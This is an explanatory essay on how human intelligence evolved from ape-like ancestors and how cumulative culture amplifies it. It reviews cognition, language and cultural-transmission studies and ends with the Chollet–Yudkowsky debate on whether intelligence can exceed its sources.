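The most complex organisms can become more complex over time even if evolution doesn't favour complexity. In a simple model, 1,000 lineages all start at the lowest possible level of complexity, 0. At each step, a lineage moves up or down one level with equal probability, except that from 0 it can only go up. After 100 steps, the average level is about 8 and the highest is probably above 30, but about half the lineages are at 6 or below. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used this kind of argument to explain why life has produced elephants while most organisms are still bacteria.

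Selection can still increase complexity in particular circumstances. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014) used digital organisms like those that evolved EQU and found that hosts became more complex when they evolved alongside parasites. In other circumstances selection favours the loss of abilities. Tapeworms descend from worms that had guts, but they have no gut and absorb food through their skin.

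## What changed between ape-like ancestors and human minds

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a population of apes that probably lived in Africa, but nobody has identified its fossils. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* uses DNA comparisons to date the split between the two lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Fossil apes and human evolution* (Almécija, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier range of 6.5 to 9.3 million years ago.

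Nobody can test the mind of the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, so researchers test living apes instead, most often chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are an imperfect substitute because their lineage has had as long to change as ours. Almécija and colleagues conclude that the ancestor was unlike any living species. Early members of the human line had hands and pelvises closer in proportion to those of older, less specialised apes than to a chimpanzee's, and their ancestor may never have walked on its knuckles. But chimpanzees seem to resemble it in brain and body size. Their muscles have also changed little. In *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017) compared more than 120 muscles of the head, neck and arms. They found only four minor changes in the chimpanzee line since it split from ours, and none in bonobos since they separated from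 chimpanzees about two million years ago.

The safest guide to the mind of the ancestor we share with chimpanzees is what several kinds of ape have in common, because a skill that only chimpanzees have may have evolved after the split. Almécija and colleagues credit the ancestor with intelligence like that of living great apes, a complex social life and probably traditions of tool use. It surely did not use language, cook or habitually walk upright, according to *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*. It can fairly be called ape-like, though not a chimpanzee. Upright walking came early in the human line, and the brain grew much later, to about three times the size of a great ape's.

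### Darwin and Wallace on human faculties

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, "great as it is, certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He found memory, curiosity, imitation and some reasoning in other animals. He also thought that countless intermediate steps filled the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape, which he considered wider than the gap between an ape and a person.

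Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, came to doubt that it could explain the human mind. Selection favours only what is useful at the time. Yet people in societies without writing had brains about as large as those of European scholars, although Wallace thought their way of life required little more intelligence than an ape's. He concluded that some higher intelligence had guided human evolution. He later made the same argument about mathematics, music and art, since skill in them could hardly have decided who survived.

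Wallace underrated how much thought it takes to track animals, find food in every season and keep allies. A mental ability can also gain a second use, as the enzyme in ducks' lenses did, so Wallace was wrong to assume that each faculty needs its own history of selection. Selection could produce a mind that can learn arithmetic without favoring arithmetic itself. Speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers, can match a row of objects in front of them but make mistakes when they have to remember how many there were. This answer to Wallace doesn't identify the underlying ability.

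### Shared intentions, and a test of children and apes

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the crucial change was social. His account centres on shared intentions, goals that people hold jointly and know they hold jointly. Two strangers walking to the same station don't share a goal in this sense, as two people carrying a table do. Moll (2017) reports that from about the age of one, infants engage in joint attention, in which two people attend to something together, and that apes do not. According to Tomasello (2007), infants also want to share interest for its own sake, as when a baby points at a dog just so someone else will look at it.

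Tomasello and Moll (2010) contrast this account with the idea that a bigger brain gave humans more of every mental ability. Young children should outperform apes on every kind of test if that idea is right, but mainly on social tests if Tomasello is right.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and care centres, and 105 children aged two and a half from a German city. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other minds. The table gives the overall scores and the scores on some individual tasks.

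| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a hidden reward as containers change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
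| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Seeing what someone was trying and failing to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The overall scores fit Tomasello's prediction, but the size of the social gap depends heavily on one task. The social score is the average of three scales, one of which consists entirely of the demonstration task, which had only three trials. Without it, the children would score about 68% and the chimpanzees 49%, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to about 20. A low score on that task doesn't prove that apes can't learn by watching. In a later reply to critics, Herrmann and colleagues explained that apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way. Laland and Seed (2021) recount in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that children copy so faithfully that they will even tap a box for no reason before raking out the reward, a step that chimpanzees leave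 out.

The children also did better on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allowed that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

Primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner argued in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008) that the comparison was unfair, because the children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone and confined, and dealt with a human. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these complaints apply equally to the physical tasks, on which the chimpanzees did well. The experimenter's species might matter more on social tasks, but where possible they had chosen tasks on which earlier studies had found no substantial effect. The children were also shyer than the apes,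 and shyness did not predict social scores.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) extended the criticism to a series of such studies. Herrmann's team compared two-year-olds with apes aged 3 to 21, most of which had grown up without the daily pointing and showing that children get. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the two apes out of eight that had been raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children, but this was not visible in the average for all eight.

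Two apes are too few to settle the matter, but they raise the possibility that apes have more of the social ability than they usually develop. The 2007 scores can't rule this out. Tomasello's evidence about beliefs has also weakened. Moll wrote that apes fail to understand what others believe, but in an experiment by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues, apes watching a film looked towards the place where an actor wrongly believed an object to be. Still, upbringing doesn't seem to close the whole gap, since no ape has learned to talk like a three-year-old child.

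### More memory and more neurons

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that human intelligence came from an increase in information capacity and required no new mental skill. Information capacity is the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, learning and attention.

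Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example shows how an increase in memory capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Suppose someone sees the letters A, B, A, B one at a time. Only at the fourth letter is it clear that the pair AB is repeating. A learner who can hold four items in memory can therefore replace the list with a rule, "repeat AB", that continues the sequence indefinitely, while a learner who can hold only three can just memorise what it saw. In computer simulations of rule learning, Cantlon and Piantadosi found that sequences shorter than about four or five items generally have no description shorter than the sequence itself, so looking for a rule brings no benefit.

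An animal with almost no memory could continue the sequence ABABAB by learning that B follows A and A follows B. But those two associations would not help it recognise that CDCD has the same pattern, and they fail on ABBABB, where B is sometimes followed by A and sometimes by another B.

Animals differ in the way the account predicts, even on tasks with arbitrary objects, where no special human instinct could help. When picking the odd one out of three objects, chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, and children aged three to five took 203. Another study compared a child and a bonobo raised with similar language experience, including a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water.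 But it had trouble with requests to hand over two things at once, which require keeping more in mind without requiring any new idea.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to the theory of computation. If a computer's memory grows too slowly with the length of its input, it can do no more than a machine with a fixed memory. If the memory grows somewhat faster, the computer can do new kinds of task, such as the bracket-matching task that no finite network can do. The theorem concerns how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit, so it is only an analogy for brains, which are all finite.

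A more serious difficulty is measuring capacity. If the only evidence that apes have low capacity is that they fail at complex tasks, low capacity can't explain the failures. Tests of simple memory offer an independent check, but the results are mixed. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, but with six numerals they scored 65% and people scored 80%. The account also doesn't easily explain why the two-and-a-half-year-olds Herrmann tested matched chimpanzees on physical tasks but did better on social ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that apes keep up with children until about age three, which doesn't fit this social gap unless social tasks take more capacity or the tests were unfair to apes.

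The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found biological support for accounts of this type by dissolving brains into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, as expected for a primate brain of its size. A rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many, because neurons get larger in bigger rodent brains.

*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024) reports that the human cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, a difference of about eight billion, and that human neurons branch more than a chimpanzee's. But researchers have not yet confirmed any type of neuron unique to humans, and other primates have versions of the brain areas that people use for language. According to *The prefrontal cortex* (Levy, 2023), monkeys and people both use the region behind the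 forehead to hold information in mind and suppress impulses, but in people its foremost part has expanded along with working memory and abstract thought.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which two species of monkey did about as well as the apes on Herrmann's tests, although monkeys have far fewer neurons than chimpanzees. In the paper's own experiment, eight ravens also matched the apes on most of the scales. Ravens pack neurons densely, but their brains are tiny. If neuron numbers explained everything, chimpanzees should easily outscore monkeys. Either the tests are too coarse to detect what extra neurons do, or the number matters less than how the neurons connect.

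Familiar types of cells could also perform a new function if they were connected differently. Three threshold units, for example, can detect when exactly one input is on, but only if they are connected correctly, and counting the units wouldn't show whether they are. Brain anatomy is therefore consistent with the capacity account but doesn't rule out other accounts.

### A new kind of representation

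In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that human and animal minds differ in kind. They accept that human minds evolved, and that other animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one stick being longer than another. In their view, only people can think about a relation apart from the things it connects, and so see that a dog is to a kennel as a bird is to a nest.

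In one test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and chooses between another identical pair and a mismatched one. An animal that understands the principle chooses the identical pair because both pairs share the relation "same". Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that chimpanzees can do this after learning tokens for "same" and "different", and that some crows and monkeys pass similar tests. Penn and colleagues argued that an animal could get such results by judging how varied each picture looks, because an identical pair has no variety. The tokens may help for an equally simple reason, by letting the animal compare two objects instead of two relations.

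Better evidence for a new kind of representation may come from an experiment in which a reward drops through a tube with two exits. Unlike the apes in the study, children hold a hand under each exit by the age of three or four, as if they had two possible futures in mind. Laland and Seed find this idea attractive but caution that the result has other interpretations.

Children acquire relational thinking in steps. One estimate cited by Cantlon and Piantadosi is that they handle relations between two things at about age two, three things at about five, and four things at about eleven. Giving them a word for the relation helps them succeed earlier. The capacity account predicts this gradual growth, but the growth doesn't refute Penn and colleagues, because a child might need both a special way of representing relations and enough memory to use it.

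### Language in one step or many

Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick trace human language to one mental operation, which joins two items into a unit. "Ate" and "marshmallows" make a unit, and adding "Wendy" to that unit makes a sentence. Because the operation can apply to its own results, it can produce unlimited sentences from a finite vocabulary. They suggest that it arose through a single genetic change in the last few hundred thousand years and helped people think before it helped them talk. This would explain how the first person to have it could benefit without anyone to talk to.

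The claim of a single step is the weakest part of this account. Bart de Boer and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a large beneficial mutation would spread more easily than a small one, but that large ones are so much rarer that a series of small changes is more likely. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that many features of language are useful even in partial form.

People also can't use the operation without limit. Few can follow "The mayor the singer the dog bit married resigned", in which a dog bit a singer, who married a mayor, who resigned. Defenders of the account attribute this to limits of memory rather than grammar. But if limited memory can hide a grammatical ability in people, it could do the same in apes. Kanzi, a bonobo raised among people, could tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil" but apparently struggled with hierarchical structure, according to *A bounded hierarchy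 framework for the evolution of syntax*. He may have lacked the operation, or only the memory to use it.

### Combined calls in wild apes

Two studies from 2025 suggest that apes combine calls without training. Berthet and colleagues studied wild bonobos, and Girard-Buttoz and colleagues studied wild chimpanzees. For each of 735 observations of calls, Berthet's team noted which of 336 features of the circumstances were present, such as what the caller was doing. In 170 cases, one call followed another within two seconds.

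The method uses the circumstances in which a call is usually made as a guide to its meaning. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* illustrates this with a chimpanzee's "ho" followed by a grunt. Chimpanzees make this pair of calls in circumstances more like those of "ho" alone and a grunt alone than those of any other call, which suggests that the pair's meaning comes from both parts.

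Combinations can be more or less like language. *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization* distinguishes trivial combinations, which only add two pieces of information, from non-trivial ones, in which structure matters. "Tall liar" is trivial because it describes someone who is tall and a liar, whereas a "good liar" need not be a good person. Berthet and colleagues reported non-trivial combinations in bonobos.

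That conclusion is in dispute. *Structure without semantics* argues that the bonobo data provide no evidence that the meanings combine. The data have almost twice as many features as combined calls, so some resemblances could easily arise by chance. Two calls in a row may also be simply two messages. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* describes this explanation for a Japanese songbird that gives an alarm and then a call that gathers others. A listener that hears both from one bird has reason enough to come and mob a predator, without any rule for combining calls. Playing recordings to listeners can help test this. Southern pied babblers respond to one such sequence more strongly than expected from the separate calls. The ape studies relied on observing the circumstances in which calls were made, so they provide less evidence about what listeners understand.

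Even if the bonobo result holds, it removes only part of the claim that human language is unique. Joining two meaningful units would no longer be uniquely human, but nobody has shown an ape putting one combination inside another. Human language also allows far more combinations. A dozen calls allow 144 ordered pairs, while 20,000 words allow 8 trillion three-word sequences, most of them nonsense. An account based on capacity predicts this mixture of shared beginnings and vast differences in scale. If bonobos do truly combine calls, then under the single-step account, the step was smaller than its defenders thought or happened before humans and apes separated.

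### Old abilities enlarged, or something new

The accounts disagree about whether human minds contain a new component, meaning a mental skill that ape-like ancestors did not have in any form.

| What changed | New component? |
| --- | --- |
| Information capacity grew (Cantlon and Piantadosi) | No, old abilities enlarged |
| The number of neurons grew (Herculano-Houzel) | No, an enlarged primate brain |
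| Shared abilities began to reinforce each other (Laland and Seed) | No, old abilities enlarged and recombined |
| People began to share goals and attention (Tomasello) | Partly, a new skill built on ape social skills |
| People began to represent abstract relations (Penn and colleagues) | Yes |
| One operation made grammar possible (Chomsky and Berwick) | Yes |

Laland and Seed reviewed memory, planning, tool use, problem-solving, social understanding and communication, and found no single trait that other animals lack and that explains human intelligence by itself. They think strong abilities in many areas amplify each other. For example, a person who can imagine next week's hunt and talk about it can compare plans with someone who imagined it differently.

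The evidence suggests that most human abilities came from enlarging and recombining older ones, because researchers keep finding simpler versions in apes and other animals. This evidence is weakest for grammar and abstract relations, where a missing skill and a shortage of memory would cause many of the same failures. The line between new and old is also not always sharp. Bacteria evolved the ability to live on citrate when an existing gene came under the control of a different genetic switch, and a brain circuit could similarly consist of old parts connected in a new way.

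None of these changes gives an individual most of the abilities of an adult in a modern society. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Much of the difference between people and apes may therefore lie in accumulated knowledge.

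## How accumulated culture lets a group exceed its members

The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, used to hunt with bone-tipped arrows. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Archers didn't have to work this out themselves, because they learned it from older people, who had learned it from their own elders. The arrows came from cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge that people improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone.

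The process has four steps:

1. Someone learns a skill from another person accurately enough to keep most of what makes it work.
2. While using it, she occasionally improves it, on purpose or by accident.
3. Other people see that her version works better and copy her instead of someone else.
4. The people who learn from them start with the improved version.

Culture accumulates through selection by results, which acts on the different ways people do things. It pools discoveries from many lifetimes, whereas a vote pools judgements that people make at one time.

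People who learn from their predecessors can know more than anyone could discover alone, even if no generation is cleverer than the last. Suppose that finding an improvement takes two years, learning an existing one takes a month, and a working life lasts 40 years. A person who starts from nothing finds 20 improvements. Her apprentice learns those in 20 months and then finds 19 more, for a total of 39. The apprentice's own apprentice reaches 57 in the same way, nearly three times what the first person found.

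These invented numbers also imply a limit. Each generation spends longer learning than the last until, at 457 improvements, too little of a working life remains to find another. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* models this constraint. People can get around it by specialising, but then a craft may depend on a few experts. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Ben-Oren and colleagues in which specialisation increased a population's knowledge but could leave that knowledge more vulnerable if the population shrank.

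Accuracy is especially important when a skill has many steps. A learner who is 99% accurate on each of the 14 steps of arrow-making gets the whole sequence right 87% of the time, while one who is 90% accurate does so 23% of the time. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews laboratory studies in which skills were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk to each other.

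### Why the number of learners matters

Henrich compares a society to a collective brain, whose abilities depend on how many people learn from one another as well as on how clever they are. In his 2004 model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner ends up worse than that person by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Results vary, though, and β measures how widely. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

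Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Each generation copies the best learner from the one before. A typical learner loses some skill in copying, but the best of N learners is expected to end up more skilled than the typical one. Skill grows if that expected lead is larger than the typical loss.

Let β be 1, and compare a hard skill, with α = 8, to an easier one, with α = 5.

| Learners | Change in the hard skill | Change in the easier skill |
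| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | +0.87 | +3.87 |
| 1,000 | −0.52 | +2.48 |

A learner of the hard skill has about one chance in 3,000 of outdoing the person she copies. The chance that at least one learner does so is 74% in a group of 4,000 and 28% in a group of 1,000. Within a dozen generations, a typical learner in the larger group would be better than the best person was at the start. In the smaller group, the hard skill decays while the easier one continues to improve. Keeping the hard skill steady takes about 1,670 learners, and each further increase of 1 in α multiplies that number by 2.7.

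The model assumes that everyone can identify the most skilled person and learn from them. Henrich shows that if people sometimes copy their parents instead, skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain it stays the same.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and canoes of sewn bark. Excavations suggest that Tasmanians had once made more. One site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards, as did fish bones at about the same time.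 Stone tools improved slightly, which fits a model in which a small population loses only its hardest skills.

Henrich argues that the Tasmanians would have had a use for the missing tools. He compares them with the Fuegians, who lived in a similar but colder climate, ate similar animals, and used bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. But the Fuegians were at least twice as numerous and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

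Other archaeologists reject his reading of the evidence. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and two colleagues conclude that the Tasmanian record contradicts the population models, according to Leiden University's summary of their paper, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016). According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a review of the archaeology found that the bone tools Tasmanians gave up were simple, and that they went on to make more complex things, such as clothes and canoes. If that is right, they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the reverse of what Henrich predicts. The dispute is mainly about the evidence, since Vaesen had found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that Henrich's mathematical results largely hold under more cautious assumptions.

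Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups, although earlier tests had given conflicting results. This correlation could also arise because better tools feed more people.

Experiments can control how many people a learner sees. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one in which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn tasks such as tying complex knots. Chains of learners who could each watch five others did much better than chains of learners who could each watch only one. In an experiment with paper planes, however, flight distance improved over the generations when each learner saw one predecessor's work but not when each saw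 the work of two or four, possibly because that was too much to remember. People working alone improved their planes about as much as the successful chains, so paper planes may be too easy to test a model about skills that are hard to copy. The number of learners probably does matter for difficult skills, but Tasmania is a doubtful example of this.

### A wheel that improved without better theories

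In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues in Lille tested whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it better. They gave students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each. Each weight had 12 positions, so there were 20,736 arrangements. The students tried to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Moving the weights towards the hub makes the wheel easier to spin, but placing some of them higher and further out gives it a better start.

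Fourteen chains of five students took part. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether their speeds would be the same.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student | Reference level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
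| Average speed on the last try (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 | About 154 is the fastest possible |
| Understanding (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 | 3.3 by guessing |

After four handovers, the wheels took about 25 seconds to travel one metre, down from about 29. This closed roughly 70% of the gap to the best possible wheel, but participants' understanding did not improve and stayed only slightly better than guessing.

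In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Wheel speed rose at much the same rate. Most theories covered only one of the two principles or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one principle mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they answered more questions correctly about that principle and fewer about the other.

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test had hidden an improvement in understanding. As they explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, one of the test's three options, "no difference", was never the right answer, but students who expected each option to be right equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. The researchers rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

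*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third run of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheels again got faster. Scores on the comparison test rose only slightly and did not track wheel speed, but the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, since it asks people to compare wheels after they have practised building them. Their own measure, the written theories, is also imperfect. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory, so some of the improvement may be good copying.

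In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd argue that a technology's improvement is not necessarily tied to how well its makers understand it. They deny ever having claimed that reasoning plays no role. The Lille students had useful hunches, and most avoided hopeless arrangements. Even if understanding does rise, the results suggest that people who only partly understand a device can bring it close to its best possible form. The experiment does not show that a chain of students outperforms an individual, because no single student got all 25 attempts.

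Cooks who prepare bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide, are a better example of people making something they don't fully understand. Many remove the poison by following a long series of steps without knowing what each step is for. But *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who don't know why a technique works may be unable to adapt it when their materials or surroundings change.

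### Can apes learn only what they could invent?

The primate researcher Claudio Tennie argues that there is a ceiling on what ape groups can accumulate. Apes have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but in his account each ape reinvents the behaviour instead of copying how to do it. Watching others helps by drawing an ape's attention to the right place or materials. On this view, however long a group lasts, its know-how stays within what its members could each invent, a range Tennie calls the zone of latent solutions.

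Apes often invent behaviours they have never seen. Captive chimpanzees have started cracking nuts and scooping algae without seeing it done, and captive gorillas have worked out for themselves the technique wild gorillas use to handle nettles. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* includes similar cases. Demonstrations can also fail. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that none of four chimpanzees learned to make and use sharp stone flakes after being shown how.

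Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 directly tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop the ball into a hole and push the drawer back. None managed it in three months, though about 75 balls lay around each box. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Within two months, 14 others had learned the skill, all after seeing it performed at least nine times. The more successes a chimpanzee had seen, the sooner it tended to learn.

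Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a box that opened only if a bee pushed a blue tab out of the way and then pushed a red one. Only the second push led to sugar. Three colonies had such boxes for 36 or 72 hours, and no bee opened one. But five of the 15 bees that foraged beside a trained demonstrator learned to open the box, after at most 13 hours together.

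Neither result settles the argument about copying. Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that their chimpanzees may have learned only which objects mattered and where to put them, which Tennie's hypothesis permits. The setting had also changed, with the box now by the indoor quarters and a person supplying the peanuts. All five successful bees had a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and a bee following closely would make nearly the same movement without imitating anything. Bridges and colleagues also can't rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box alone.

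How the animals learned matters less for the ceiling. If being with others lets an animal acquire a skill it would not have acquired alone, its abilities have exceeded what it could invent, whether or not it copied know-how. The larger gap in the evidence is that people supplied both inventions. The two chimpanzees needed eight days of coaching, and the demonstrator bees would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put sugar under it. A species that can learn more than it can invent still needs occasional inventors. Neither experiment tested whether animals would improve the trick and pass on the better version.

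Later in 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues looked for signs of cultural accumulation in wild chimpanzees. They compared genetic traces of migration between populations with the behaviours those populations share, and concluded that a few of the most complex tool traditions had probably built up in steps as migrants carried them from group to group. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the steps, but it fits Henrich's view that contact between groups matters.

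### Accumulating without running out

In a 2024 article, the anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman argue that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, with no evident end to the kinds of thing people can pass on and build upon. Animal traditions eventually run out of possible improvements. They think researchers have been wrong to look for the human difference in accumulation or faithful transmission, since other species also accumulate changes to their traditions and pass them on faithfully.

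They suggest that the reason lies in how people organise actions. Cooking a meal involves smaller goals, such as chopping and boiling, and each of these can contain smaller goals of its own. A mind that can nest goals this way and remember the whole plan can always add another part. The chimpanzees' sequence with the ball and drawer, by contrast, leaves little to improve once an animal has mastered it.

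Open-endedness explains something that accurate copying does not. McMullin draws a similar distinction in his reading of von Neumann, between growing complexity and self-copying. Open-endedness is also hard to test, because every observed tradition is finite, and an animal tradition that seems to have stopped developing may only be developing slowly.

### How much of the gap culture explains

Capable people do badly without the right knowledge, and this is the best argument for giving culture most of the credit. In 1860 Robert Burke set out to cross Australia with plenty of equipment, and he starved the next year in country where Aboriginal people lived well. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, neither advanced technology nor long exposure to the place helped his expedition. Burke had the same kind of brain as the Aboriginal people around him,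 so their knowledge made the difference.

Derex and Boyd add that learning on one's own takes too much time. Even a genius who could design an Arctic kayak from driftwood and sealskin would need warm clothes and harpoons before it was any use. Children have trouble inventing even simple tools, but make them easily once someone has shown them how.

Culture also works much faster than genes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich note in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently, human artifacts were not obviously more complex than termite mounds and other things made by animals with limited intelligence and no cultural learning. But natural selection needs a very long time to produce a new kind of builder, while people can change their designs within a lifetime.

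But knowledge does little for a mind that can't absorb it. Even apes that grow up among people never learn to talk as children do. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that most theories of cumulative technology concentrate on social skills and neglect the ability to reason about physical things. Someone had to notice that a barbed point holds a fish better, and the people who copied it had to see that the barb mattered.

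The two explanations also depend on each other. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) propose in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that hunting and gathering led early humans to live in fluid, cooperative camps, and that mental abilities for teaching, copying and combining ideas evolved as adaptations to that life. If so, better minds made more culture possible, which in turn favoured better minds. The gap would then result from both acting together, and couldn't be divided into a percentage for each.

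People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no farming, metalworking or writing, so accumulated culture probably accounts for nearly all the growth in human capabilities since then. It explains much less of the difference between a human child and a young chimpanzee raised in the same house, because both are surrounded by the same culture and only the child absorbs most of it.

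## What the argument from human origins shows

The argument from human origins starts with the fact that some seven million years ago our ancestors had ape-like minds, and their descendants have walked on the Moon. If human abilities arose from ape-like ones, then being built from lesser abilities does not by itself limit a system to those abilities. People draw two conclusions from this, one much stronger than the other.

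The weak form is a test for other arguments:

1. Humans descend from ancestors with ape-like abilities.
2. Humans can reliably do things that those ancestors could not do at all.
3. So at least one kind of system has exceeded the sources it came from.
4. So if an argument for a ceiling would have applied equally well to those ancestors, something in it is wrong.

Anyone who claims to prove that machines cannot surpass people has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't imply that people could never have surpassed their ape ancestors. Real limits, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, pass this test because they applied to those ancestors and still apply to us.

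The strong form is a prediction, and it needs further premises:

5. The processes that carried humans past their ancestors, or good substitutes for them, also work on systems built from human abilities.
6. Human abilities are not close to the limit of what is possible.
7. People will go on running such processes.
8. So systems built from human abilities will exceed human ones.

The first two premises are about the past, and hardly any biologist doubts them. The next three are about engineering and what people will choose to do, and what happened with apes is poor evidence about either.

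### The chimpanzee test

François Chollet's 2017 essay attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes his main evidence, which is that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Chollet also argued that brains matter less than people think. He saw no sign that someone with an IQ of 170 is likely to achieve more in a field than someone with 130, and noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126.

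Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole might eventually build something more intelligent than a person. But he thought that no individual, whether a person or a superhuman machine, could design something more intelligent than itself.

In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky repeatedly asked why Chollet's arguments don't also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. For example, the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't mean that no human can reach the Moon. The table applies Yudkowsky's question to five of Chollet's points.

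| Chollet's point | The same point about ape-like ancestors |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence depends on a body, surroundings and other minds | Theirs did too, and their descendants still became far more capable |
| A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them | Their descendants' brains grew and became more capable |
| People with very high IQs are more prone to some mental illnesses | Unusually clever apes may have had similar troubles |
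| Exceptional people achieve only a little more than others | Exceptional apes presumably did too |
| No individual has designed a greater intelligence | No ape did either |

The first four points may be true, but they do not imply a ceiling on capability. The claim about design is harder to dismiss because no ape designed us, so it was true of apes and remained true after humans appeared. The test therefore does not refute Chollet's claim as a claim about designers, but it does show that greater intelligence can arise without a designer.

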